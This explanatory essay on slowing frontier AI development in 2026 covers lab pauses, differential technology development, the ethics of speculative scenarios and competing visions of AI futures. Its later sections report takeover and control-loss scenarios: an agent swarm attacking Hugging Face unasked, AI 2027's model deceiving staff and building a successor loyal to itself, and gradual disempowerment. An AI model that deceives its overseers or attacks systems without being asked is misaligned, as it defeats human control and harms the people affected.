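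The developers compete in both versions of the game, but competition forces them to race only in the first. A claim of inevitability must therefore depend on the payoffs, which people can change. A fine of 1.5 for racing alone would have the same effect as the accidents. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. Regulation might be necessary even if accidents are likely, since a developer has little reason to fear an accident that mostly hurts other people unless the law makes the developer pay for it.

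Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories. We would expect this from a company that is willing to slow down if assured that its rivals will too. But it is only weak evidence that the companies are in an assurance game, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to believe that it will pause.

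Verification would make such offers more credible. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they can check whether the company keeps its commitments. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic, which Amodei runs and which makes Claude, committed to the idea at once, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

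Companies would also need to agree on what to measure. OpenAI has proposed thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. According to the same article, a court might treat competitors as a cartel if they simply agreed to slow down, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

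An American company that considers pausing may also worry about Chinese rivals. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. Chinese companies train some models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods, so they would have less to learn from. If this is right, the United States would lose less by pausing alone than it may seem, though the argument doesn't show that it would lose nothing.

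### The pauses of 2026

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to The Decoder, the signatories wanted governments and companies to develop the means to slow down if necessary, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a pause. Their request was much more modest than that of an open letter of October 2025, described by the Center for AI Safety, in which more than 50,000 people called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

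In September, the legislators behind three American state laws on AI safety went further than the employees. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they asked the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and argued that a coordinated slowdown was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it also suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI later said this had come at a "real competitive cost" and complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

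A government can oppose a general slowdown in AI and still keep a particular product off the market. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by rejecting a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. But Trump's administration had already restricted particular models that summer. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

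Some cooperation has followed. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from late September, recommends steps similar to the embedded evaluators. He also welcomes a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

Amodei published that second essay on 30 November and announced in it that Anthropic had delayed its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, will not begin before January. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.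 He says no safety incident prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend, and to protect it from theft.

Smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But Amodei says he will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January. Anthropic has meanwhile moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

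Amodei also asked for legislation that would bind his competitors. He suggested a waiting period of roughly 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help develop the next one. On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports their argument that shared standards would stop cautious companies from falling behind less careful ones. But they did not explain what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

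Others doubt that the industry should slow down, or that it will. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, sees no need for a slowdown. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay but thinks that research is unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would do little to delay the creation of agents, since a company could build and use them privately.

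Calls for a slowdown may also be self-interested. Karpf notes that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, thinks a slowdown would help the companies financially because each new generation of models costs so much more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose by 16% on the day it announced its delay, although a broker also recommended them that day and they joined a major stock index. Restraint will be easier to arrange if pausing costs a company less than its managers feared, whatever their motives.

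### What a few weeks can show

These pauses are evidence against the claim that no company can slow down alone. Anthropic delayed an important stage of its work without any promise that OpenAI would do the same, and OpenAI had earlier made what it considered a real sacrifice.

In the pauses of 2026, companies stopped particular activities and planned to resume them, so the pauses are not evidence that people can prevent fully substituting agents from ever existing. Amodei still thinks that halting AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that promise is so far untested. Barnett and colleagues deny only that people can forgo the technology, so the pauses do not contradict their claim.

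By a rough calculation, these delays are small. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, it grows by about 30% in six weeks. A company that lost all of that progress would be six weeks behind where it would have been, and smaller-scale research should recover some of the loss.

A pause with no planned end would be better evidence about prevention, especially if it continued after a rival had begun to profit from racing. So would a law that kept a finished and profitable kind of agent off the market for years. Neither would prove that the restraint was permanent, but each would be a much harder test than a six-week delay.

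### Must agents outcompete tools?

People might also redirect AI towards tools that assist workers. Barnett and colleagues think agents will eventually outcompete such tools, and they give the example of cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm makes a cleaner faster, but she still has to be there. With fully autonomous robots, a company could clean a thousand rooms at once with no workers. To add hypothetical numbers, if a tool cut the time per room from 60 minutes to 6, a thousand rooms would still take 100 hours of somebody's time.

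The example works because a person adds little once a robot can clean properly, but in other jobs people may add more than they cost. Suppose a clerk who checks an agent's payments costs $30 an hour and catches errors worth $50 an hour. Her employer will keep her, even though the agent could make the payments alone. If the agent improves until she catches only $20 of errors an hour, the employer will want to replace her. The argument therefore holds only if people's contribution falls below their cost in virtually every job. Barnett and colleagues expect this in the long run, but cleaning rooms is too easy a case to establish it.

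Drago also replies that AI companies depend on a small number of exceptionally talented people, who can choose what to work on. Meta reportedly raised its offer to one researcher from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. If enough of these people preferred to build tools, the tools would improve faster. But their influence may not last, because AI companies are also trying to automate AI research.

His other reply is that the threat to jobs will create customers for technology that keeps workers competitive, much as fast food creates customers for weight-loss drugs. There are far more individual workers than large employers, so the makers of these tools could get feedback from more customers and improve their products faster. Drago admits that this works only while ordinary people have money to spend, which they may not if agents take many jobs first, so he wants investment in the tools now. His own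 company, Workshop Labs, develops AI for individual users, so he has a commercial interest in this view, as Barnett and colleagues do in theirs.

The Foresight Institute's Tool AI scenario describes a future without full agents in more detail. Developers build powerful systems with limited ability to act on their own, and society gets many of the benefits that people expect from more autonomous AI. Nearly all the experts interviewed for the scenario preferred this kind of future, at least in the near term. A commenter found this surprising, since only one of 39 respondents to his own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had favoured banning AI agents. One of the scenario's organisers replied that the experts had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim arrangement that would give society time to prepare, and might have answered differently about a permanent one.

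None of this prevents anyone from building agents. Even if most firms preferred tools, a few customers with different needs could give a developer enough reason to build a full substitute for human workers. Good tools could still greatly reduce the number of people agents replace.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The more general idea behind Drago's proposal is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones rather than stopping technology as a whole. Bostrom introduced the term in his 2002 paper. He doubted that bans could stop a profitable technology, but thought people could influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. For example, he wanted vaccines and sensors developed quickly and biological weapons delayed as long as possible.

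Drago's main example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels long had no good substitute, but governments and investors paid to develop alternatives before they were competitive, and renewable energy can now compete on cost. Barnett and colleagues treat energy as an easy case because it has many substitutes. Drago replies that some of these exist only because people deliberately developed them. This is a weakness in the substitutes test, because a technology that is irreplaceable today may have a rival later if somebody pays to develop one.

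The comparison with AI is less convincing in other ways. Customers can switch from coal to solar power as soon as the price is right because both supply the same electricity, but a tool that needs a worker does not offer an employer the same thing as an agent that needs no worker. Solar power also took decades to become cheap, and Drago himself accepts that there may be much less time with AI. Renewable energy has changed how people produce electricity, but they still burn coal.

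Differential development explains why a delay can matter even if agents are certain to arrive. Suppose that agents capable of a new kind of cyberattack will arrive in 2030, and an effective defence in 2032. People would be exposed for two years. Developers could halve that period by delaying the agents by a year or producing the defence a year sooner, and eliminate it by doing both. A six-week delay would shorten the exposure by only about 6%, but Amodei hopes that pacing will gain "an extra year or two", which could make a large difference.

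The benefit of a delay depends on what people do with the extra time. If a pause also stops work on the defence, the agents and the defence both arrive later and the gap between them remains. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He believes today's models can teach them a great deal, so researchers can now use a delay to make progress on safety.

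It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen gives the example of Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, a seemingly defensive technology that might make a country more willing to strike first because it would no longer fear retaliation. Views also change. In 2002, Bostrom considered superintelligence worth promoting despite its dangers, because it could help people manage other threats such as dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, though he finds it at least plausible that such work will prove essential. He recommends that independent reviewers regularly reassess whether a line of work still reduces risk.

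## When a speculative scenario deserves attention

People can use a delay well only if they have thought about what might follow it. That means spending time on events that may never happen, often before anybody can say how likely they are. In the 2000s, philosophers argued over whether this was worthwhile for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter on a scale of billionths of a metre.

### How the "if" disappears

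Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised a pattern of argument that he kept finding in discussions of future technology. One of his examples concerns molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build objects molecule by molecule. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Molecular manufacturing might be achievable within 20 to 50 years.
2. If it were, goods would be so abundant that we would have to reorganise our economies.
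3. Therefore, we need to start preparing for abundance.

The third step could be false even if the first two are true. Reaching it requires either evidence that molecular manufacturing is coming or a reason to prepare in case it does. Readers can easily miss this gap because they are already thinking about how to prepare. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional". In *Against nanoethics*, the physicist Richard Jones, who heard Nordmann present the idea, adds that when ethicists discuss such a future, they make it look more credible and inevitable than anyone has shown it to be.

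Nordmann's most extreme example is about ageing. One can reasonably say that if we could make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. The shortened version is that anyone who doubts that research will soon bring immortality is complicit in murder.

He contrasts these arguments with the warning that the sea will cover the Netherlands within a few decades if warming continues. People who heard such warnings asked two questions about the present, whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it, and nobody tried to work out an ethics for life under water.

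Extending a trend can also hide the "if" in a scenario. Between 2002 and 2006, devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating went from 2 bits a minute to 40, or about five letters a minute. The draft minutes of one workshop suggested that similar progress might bring them close to the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann doubted that this rate would continue. He also thought that choosing letters by concentrating was quite different from transmitting a thought, so no existing trend led from one to the other. The same doubt applies when somebody extends METR's chart from software tasks to every job.

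Nordmann also distinguishes what is physically possible, meaning that no law of nature forbids it, from what engineers can build. When Barnett and colleagues say that a machine can in principle do anything a worker does, they are claiming that such a machine is physically possible, which doesn't imply that anybody knows how to build it.

### What became of molecular nanotechnology

Nordmann wrote mainly about human enhancement, but molecular manufacturing is easier to check today. The idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described tiny machines called assemblers. Molecular manufacturing is much more ambitious than most of what people call nanotechnology. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that carbon nanotubes and folded DNA count as nanotechnology, although neither lets anyone program the manufacture of large objects.

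In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology by around 2025 and superhuman AI by 2029. Jones concludes in *The slow road to digital matter* that Drexler's vision "remains largely unrealised", while AI has made huge progress.

There are several explanations for the delay in molecular manufacturing. A writer in The New Atlantis complained that Congress had wanted some federal money to go to it, but virtually all of the money went to more ordinary research. A commenter on the forum post *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* thinks Drexler underestimated the basic science, partly because atoms fit together in only a limited range of shapes. Drexler argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AI has now removed some of the obstacles. Nobody funded the research on a large scale, so we can't tell how much a lack of money contributed to the delay.

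Nordmann wanted a scientific academy to examine whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the American nanotechnology programme, examined this question. The Foresight Institute, which promotes the technology, welcomed the result in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. According to the institute, the reviewers called the existing theoretical work "visionary engineering analysis" and recommended experiments to test its key principles. This was a sensible response to an uncertain possibility, because a few experiments cost far less than preparing an economy for abundance.

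The outcome supports Nordmann's advice about molecular manufacturing, but he was equally suspicious of speculation about AI. His list of shortened arguments includes the proposal to change criminal law to hold intelligent machines responsible. He also criticised Bostrom for writing in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false. Nordmann replied that we shouldn't take something seriously just because nobody has proved it impossible. This was a fair logical point, but anyone who ignored AI for that reason would have been badly prepared for 2026. Showing that an argument lacks support isn't enough to predict whether the scenario it describes will come true.

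### What speculation displaces

Even harmless speculation takes time that could be spent on other problems. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, argue that speculation about nanotechnology took time away from valuable work. Ethicists were debating the privacy of people whose brain implants might one day reveal their thoughts, but they mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which was already helping patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter moods and even personalities. They also paid little attention to remote monitoring devices, which were likely to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals.

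Nordmann and Rip accept that thought experiments are a normal part of philosophy, but they want "reality checks" on promises about technology because few institutions hold anyone accountable for exaggerated ones. Ethicists may not be neutral judges either. Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025) point out in *From Nano to Quantum* that ethicists have reasons to emphasise a technology's novelty, including the funding it attracts.

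In his essay *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that attention to future risks doesn't have to reduce attention to present harms. Concern about one problem may increase or reduce concern about another, he argues, and only evidence can settle which. He is probably right about public interest, because a person who starts to worry about future agents may also become curious about the software that screens job applications today. But Nordmann and Rip's argument is strongest where a budget or a number of working hours is fixed, because an inspector who spends a day on one case can't spend that day on another.

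Attention is also a matter of degree. *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively recommends that two or three people spend at least half their time on advanced nanotechnology. That would be a reasonable way to monitor an unlikely technology without distracting everyone else.

### When an unlikely outcome justifies preparation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache argued in a 2008 reply to Nordmann that ethicists should concentrate on whatever matters most, even if it is neither current nor likely. A severe enough outcome can justify preparation even if it will probably never happen, just as a family insures its house against fire. Refusing to consider speculative scenarios is itself a judgement about priorities that needs a defence, because it assumes that no such scenario is important.

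We can put the argument in numbers. Let p be the chance that a scenario comes true, L the loss it would cause, and s the share of that loss that preparation would prevent. The expected benefit of preparing is then

p × s × L.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1%, L is $100 billion and s is 10%. The expected benefit is $100 million, so a programme that costs $20 million looks well worth it. But if the same $20 million could prevent $150 million of harm elsewhere, it would be better spent there. Roache's approach can therefore include the opportunity cost that Nordmann and Rip describe.

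The decision also depends on what would happen if people waited. Starting now gives an expected net benefit of $80 million. Suppose that clear evidence will arrive in two years, and that preparation begun then would still prevent 9% of the loss. People would spend the $20 million only if the scenario turned out to be real, so the expected cost would fall to $0.2 million and the expected net benefit would be $89.8 million. Waiting would then be better, even though the possible loss is enormous. If a late start could prevent only 2% of the loss, the expected net benefit of waiting would be $19.8 million, and starting now would be better.

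Roache's argument fails when nobody has any basis for estimating p. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticises what it calls the nontrivial probability gambit, which is giving a doubtful claim a small but non-negligible probability, such as 1%, and relying on the high stakes to complete the argument. In the example above, if p were one in a million, the expected benefit would be only $10,000. The fact that nobody has ruled out a scenario doesn't justify giving it a 1% chance. We may also not know whether preparation would help, and s could be negative if preparing sped up a dangerous technology.

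Nordmann's advice to concentrate on the present stops working when waiting is harmful. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (De Jong, 2025) discusses the Collingridge dilemma, in which people know too little about a new technology to guide it well, but by the time they know enough, it has become hard to change. One response is to keep designs flexible, but that doesn't always help. For example, a large quantum computer could break much of the security that protects computer networks, however flexible its design.

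De Jong suggests first asking who is promoting a vision of a technology and what they take for granted, and leaving detailed questions about consequences until the technology is better understood. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, similarly argues that people can imagine futures without predicting them, to explore alternatives or examine somebody's assumptions.

Nordmann would accept much of this. He thinks one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that people are using it to justify research that already has funding. Agents that replace workers meet this test, because investors are paying companies to build them. He would ask why anybody should now accept the goal of replacing workers, rather than how people would spend their days after reaching it.

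### Lazar's four conditions

Lazar tries to look ahead without the kind of speculation that Nordmann criticised. He thinks this is especially worthwhile when four conditions hold:

- The technology is progressing rapidly.
- A discovery could spread from the laboratory to the whole of society in a short time.
- The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
- People have some way to influence the outcome in advance.

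The second condition is the most disputable. Others have argued that research often takes a long time to lead to useful products. Lazar replies that AI companies already supply software to billions of people and can update it over the internet. Google's founders took about five years to bring their search method from a doctoral project to hundreds of millions of users, while by 2010 Facebook could apply a new research result to 700 million users within months. These examples show how quickly a company can release a product, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly a hospital would trust an agent to order its medicines.

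On the fourth condition, Lazar compares AI with cloning. An ethicist can advise a government on whether to permit cloning but usually can't change how it works, whereas developers can build safeguards into an agent before releasing it. Molecular manufacturing in 2007 would have done badly on this condition too, because there was no working assembler to make safer.

### The technological horizon

Lazar limits his method to what he calls the technological horizon, the range of possible futures we can understand from present systems and institutions. A scenario lies inside it if the AI is a plausible extension of today's and the society around it is broadly like ours. Beyond the horizon there are too many possibilities to study and no actual system to improve. About the only way to influence an imaginary system is to stop AI research.

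Within the horizon, Lazar looks for features of a system that would make good or bad outcomes more likely in the society that receives it, rather than trying to predict the overall outcome. For example, he expects agents to concentrate power further, because they will greatly extend what their users can do and a few large technology companies already have considerable power over the platforms people use. This is a claim about a tendency, which laws or a different design could counteract, so it avoids the mistake of treating one outcome as inevitable. But it is harder to refute than a forecast, because if power stayed dispersed, something else might have counteracted the tendency.

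He considers three futures open for agents based on language models. They might stall for years because they are unreliable, do nearly everything a competent computer user does equally well, or far exceed people in every respect. The table applies his method to these futures, partly with his own examples.

| Future | A feature that matters | What it makes more likely | What people could do now |
|---|---|---|---|
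| Agents stall on reliability | They succeed often enough that users stop checking | Occasional expensive mistakes, such as paying a forged invoice | Require a person's approval for large payments |
| Agents match a competent computer user | One agent can use almost any program on a person's behalf | The agent's supplier gains influence over what people buy and read | Let users switch suppliers and take their data with them |
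| Agents far exceed people | They act much faster than people and can copy themselves | Markets and laws designed for people stop working well | Ask developers how voters would keep control |

These measures make sense even when nobody knows which future will arrive. As of late 2026, agents seem to be between the first two futures. They can finish some long tasks but fall short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee.

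### Is transformative AI inside the horizon?

Lazar uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that rapidly changes almost every part of society and has unprecedented abilities that are hard to foresee in detail. An agent that could reliably fill whole roles and set its own goals would be an example. He admits that this sounds like a poor subject for his method, because predicting the results of unlimited scientific progress would be like predicting what somebody would do with infinite wishes from a genie.

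Lazar thinks that whether transformative AI falls inside the horizon depends on whether it will come from systems that resemble today's in the relevant ways, and whether the rest of the world will look much as it does now when it arrives. He answers yes to both and concludes that transformative AI is probably inside the horizon, though he accepts that reasonable experts disagree. He sees a non-trivial chance that it will arrive within a decade, most likely from the companies that lead the field today.

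His evidence for the first answer is rather weak. He notes that R1, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is substantially similar in design to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. But somebody who understood GPT-2 perfectly in 2019 would still have struggled to say what R1 could do, let alone how people would use it. We can study and regulate a familiar design without learning much about its effects.

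Lazar therefore recommends some cautious ways to think about transformative AI. One is to examine the plans of the people who want to build it. If a company aims to create superintelligence and has not considered how voters could control it, that is a reason to object now, even if it never succeeds. Another is to look for assumptions that would fail if transformative AI arrived. For example, many political theories assume that people have roughly similar abilities and depend on one another, which might not be true of agents that can copy and merge themselves.

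Progress since Lazar's essay appeared in April 2025 has brought more abilities within the horizon. For example, an agent that could do a week's work is easier to imagine now than it was then. The models of 2026 are also still recognisable descendants of those he discussed, which supports his first answer.

In calendar time, however, the horizon may be closer. If the length of task that agents can complete doubled once a year, someone planning two years ahead would have to imagine agents that can handle tasks 4 times as long. At the reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks would be about 100 times as long. Companies are also using AI to speed up their own research, which makes it less safe to assume that later systems will resemble today's or that the world will stay much the same until they arrive. Transformative AI could therefore be close in time and still be hard to reason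 about.

### Four questions to ask about an agent scenario

Before spending much time on a scenario, a reader can ask:

1. **Which present fact supports the "if"?** A working system, a measured trend or a funded project counts. The fact that nobody has proved the scenario impossible does not.
2. **What could somebody do about it now?** If the answer is nothing, the scenario may still be interesting, but there is little reason to treat it as urgent.
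3. **What would attention to it displace?** The answer should name something specific, such as an inspector's time or a family's savings.
4. **What would be lost by waiting for better evidence?** The loss is large if a choice will soon become hard to reverse, and small if people could act just as well later.

Criminals may learn to trick AI agents that run payroll into paying them. This scenario deserves some attention even if nobody can yet say how likely the thefts are. Firms already use AI agents, and the agents make mistakes. Having a clerk approve payments would take a few minutes a day. A firm that waited would learn about the problem from the first thefts.

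Suppose a thirty-year-old reads that agents will do all the work by 2040 and make everybody rich, so she need not save for a pension. The rapid progress of agents gives some support to the prediction about work, but it doesn't show that she would receive a share of the wealth. If she stops saving, she may later lack money she needs. If she keeps saving for a few more years while she waits for evidence, she only has less to spend in the meantime, and she can stop later. The scenario may be well worth discussing, but it gives her little reason to change her plans yet.

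## Comparing optimistic and pessimistic visions

Even if agents do all the work by 2040, the thirty-year-old's retirement could go several ways. A government that taxes the agents' owners might pay her a generous income. If it doesn't, she could be poor in a very rich country, and if nobody can control the agents, her savings may not matter at all. Optimists and pessimists often agree about what agents will be able to do and disagree about something else. To find out what, we can ask the same five questions about each vision:

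- How fast does AI's capability grow?
- How fast do agents diffuse, meaning spread from the laboratory and first products into ordinary use?
- Do agents reliably do what people intend?
- Who receives the gains?
- How do governments, companies and other institutions respond?

Some writers leave one of these questions unanswered, and readers can easily assume an answer that matches the tone of the piece.

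### Two visions of abundance

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei describes what could happen if everything goes right. He starts from "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, but he focused mainly on the five to ten years afterwards.

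He doesn't expect everything to change overnight. More intelligence may be little use to a scientist who is waiting for cells to grow, and missing data, chaotic systems, laws, people's habits and the limits of physics can also hold up progress. But he thinks extra intelligence would help biology a great deal. By his estimate, more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes, and the same few researchers often make several of them. If AI made such discoveries ten times as common, a decade would bring as many as a century does now. He hopes to see most diseases defeated within that decade.

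He is less sure that the gains will reach everybody. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in developing countries, which he says would lift sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. He puts the region's income at about $2,000 per person, so after ten years it would be

$2,000 × 1.2^10 ≈ $12,400,

which is close to China's figure of roughly $13,000. After five years it would be only about $5,000. Even the dream scenario therefore needs the full decade, and longer if the population grows. Amodei also sees no strong reason why AI should favour democracy or peace. In the long run, he thinks, society will need a new way to provide for people whose work has no economic value.

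Barnett and colleagues promise similar benefits with fewer conditions. They expect full automation to produce cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today, followed by an age of invention. People might eliminate chronic pain and choose their emotional states precisely. Barnett and colleagues want to hasten full automation because of these benefits.

However, they don't discuss whether the agents would do what people intend or who would own them. Both omissions weaken the case for haste. A cleaner who loses her job to a robot benefits from a new drug only if somebody pays for it. Amodei is just as excited about new drugs, but he treats their distribution as a problem that people may fail to solve.

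### The same machines, with the dangers included

Fifteen months later, Amodei used the same definition of powerful AI in a much darker essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He asked the reader to imagine a new country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. A national security adviser would wonder whether the country was hostile, whether terrorists or a dictator could use it, and what would happen to everyone else's jobs. Amodei thought such AI might be only one or two years away.

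Amodei's argument about jobs starts with farming. When machines did 90% of a farm job, a worker could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, so her work became more valuable. When machines took over almost all of it, people moved to factories. Amodei bets "pretty strongly" that this pattern won't repeat with AI. AI is improving faster than earlier machines did and can do many kinds of office work at once, so a junior accountant can't easily escape by becoming a junior lawyer. Developers also look for tasks a model does badly and train the next model on them. He predicts AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, a warning he first gave in 2025.

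Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends Amodei's remedies more than his warnings. Those remedies include progressive taxation, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) adds wage insurance and, if job losses prove large and permanent, long-term income support. He fears that without such measures the economy will grow very fast and stay extremely unequal. He also wants independent experts to test the most powerful models, much as regulators test aircraft, and the government to be able to block dangerous ones.

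Amodei's fears about control grew that summer, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. In September, he warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the internet by infecting huge numbers of computers. But he has never accepted that disaster is inevitable. In his November essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of catastrophe, because developers and governments can change the odds.

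### Three ways to lose control

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the odds are hopeless with anything like present methods. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Developers grow an AI rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody chooses the goals that result.
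2. Those goals may differ greatly from what the developers wanted. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, for example, yet people invented contraception.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would find other uses for the resources that keep people alive, and nobody could stop it from taking them.
4. Developers could not learn from their mistakes, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

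The forecast in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional and has no date. They want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. They are therefore far more pessimistic than Barnett and colleagues about what advanced AI would do, but more optimistic that people can refuse to build it.

Amodei criticises a related argument that an AI trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with all of them and so come to seek it everywhere. He calls this a vague conceptual argument that people mistake for proof. In Anthropic's research, models seem to pick up many humanlike personalities from their training text rather than pursue one goal single-mindedly. This is useful evidence against a specific prediction about power-seeking, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument requires only that an AI have some goal that conflicts with human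 survival. Amodei accepts that a model could develop strange, persistent and destructive behaviour, perhaps by imitating the rebellious machines of science fiction. The remaining dispute is over how likely this is and whether developers could correct it in time.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. So the success of safeguards on current models, which Amodei can cite, does not settle his disagreement with Zvi.

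*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story whose outcome depends on a single decision. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each generation of agents to help build the next. By the autumn of 2027, its latest model does AI research better than its staff, who find evidence that the model is deceiving them. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese rival only months behind.

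In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee keeps using the model. The model designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to people, and governments gradually trust the new system with the economy and the armed forces. In 2030 the new system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the model, brings in outside researchers and builds replacements whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives, but it follows instructions. Most people become much richer, while the small group that controls it gains enormous power.

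*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any such deception. Governments need people as taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need them as workers and customers. This gives ordinary people some influence even when nobody in power cares about them. If AI systems gradually take over these roles, that influence shrinks. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less reason to fear a strike, and those companies can use some of their profits to lobby for friendlier laws. This could happen even if each step looked sensible to whoever took it and every agent followed its owner's instructions perfectly.

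This argument is especially important for anyone who expects good safety research to be enough, because such research could prevent the outcome in the race ending and still leave most people with no way to influence how their society develops. The argument's weak point is its assumption that influence depends mainly on economic usefulness. Pensioners, for instance, do little paid work but have considerable political power in many democracies. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote in countries whose governments still depend on other people's work.

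### A future that arrives slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, set out a different view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slow process of organisations changing to make good use of them. They often compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings, machines and working practices.

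Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path. A hospital, for example, has to connect an agent to its records, train its staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes. In the long run, they still expect AI to automate most of today's cognitive tasks, while people increasingly work on controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them.

The pace of diffusion makes a great difference to workers. Suppose, as a simplified example, that agents eventually replace 80% of the people in an occupation. If this takes five years, 16% of the original jobs disappear each year. If it takes 32 years, 2.5% disappear each year. In an occupation where people work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, about 2.5% of the workforce also retires each year. At the slower pace, employers could therefore shrink the occupation without dismissing anybody, though young people would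 have to look for work elsewhere.

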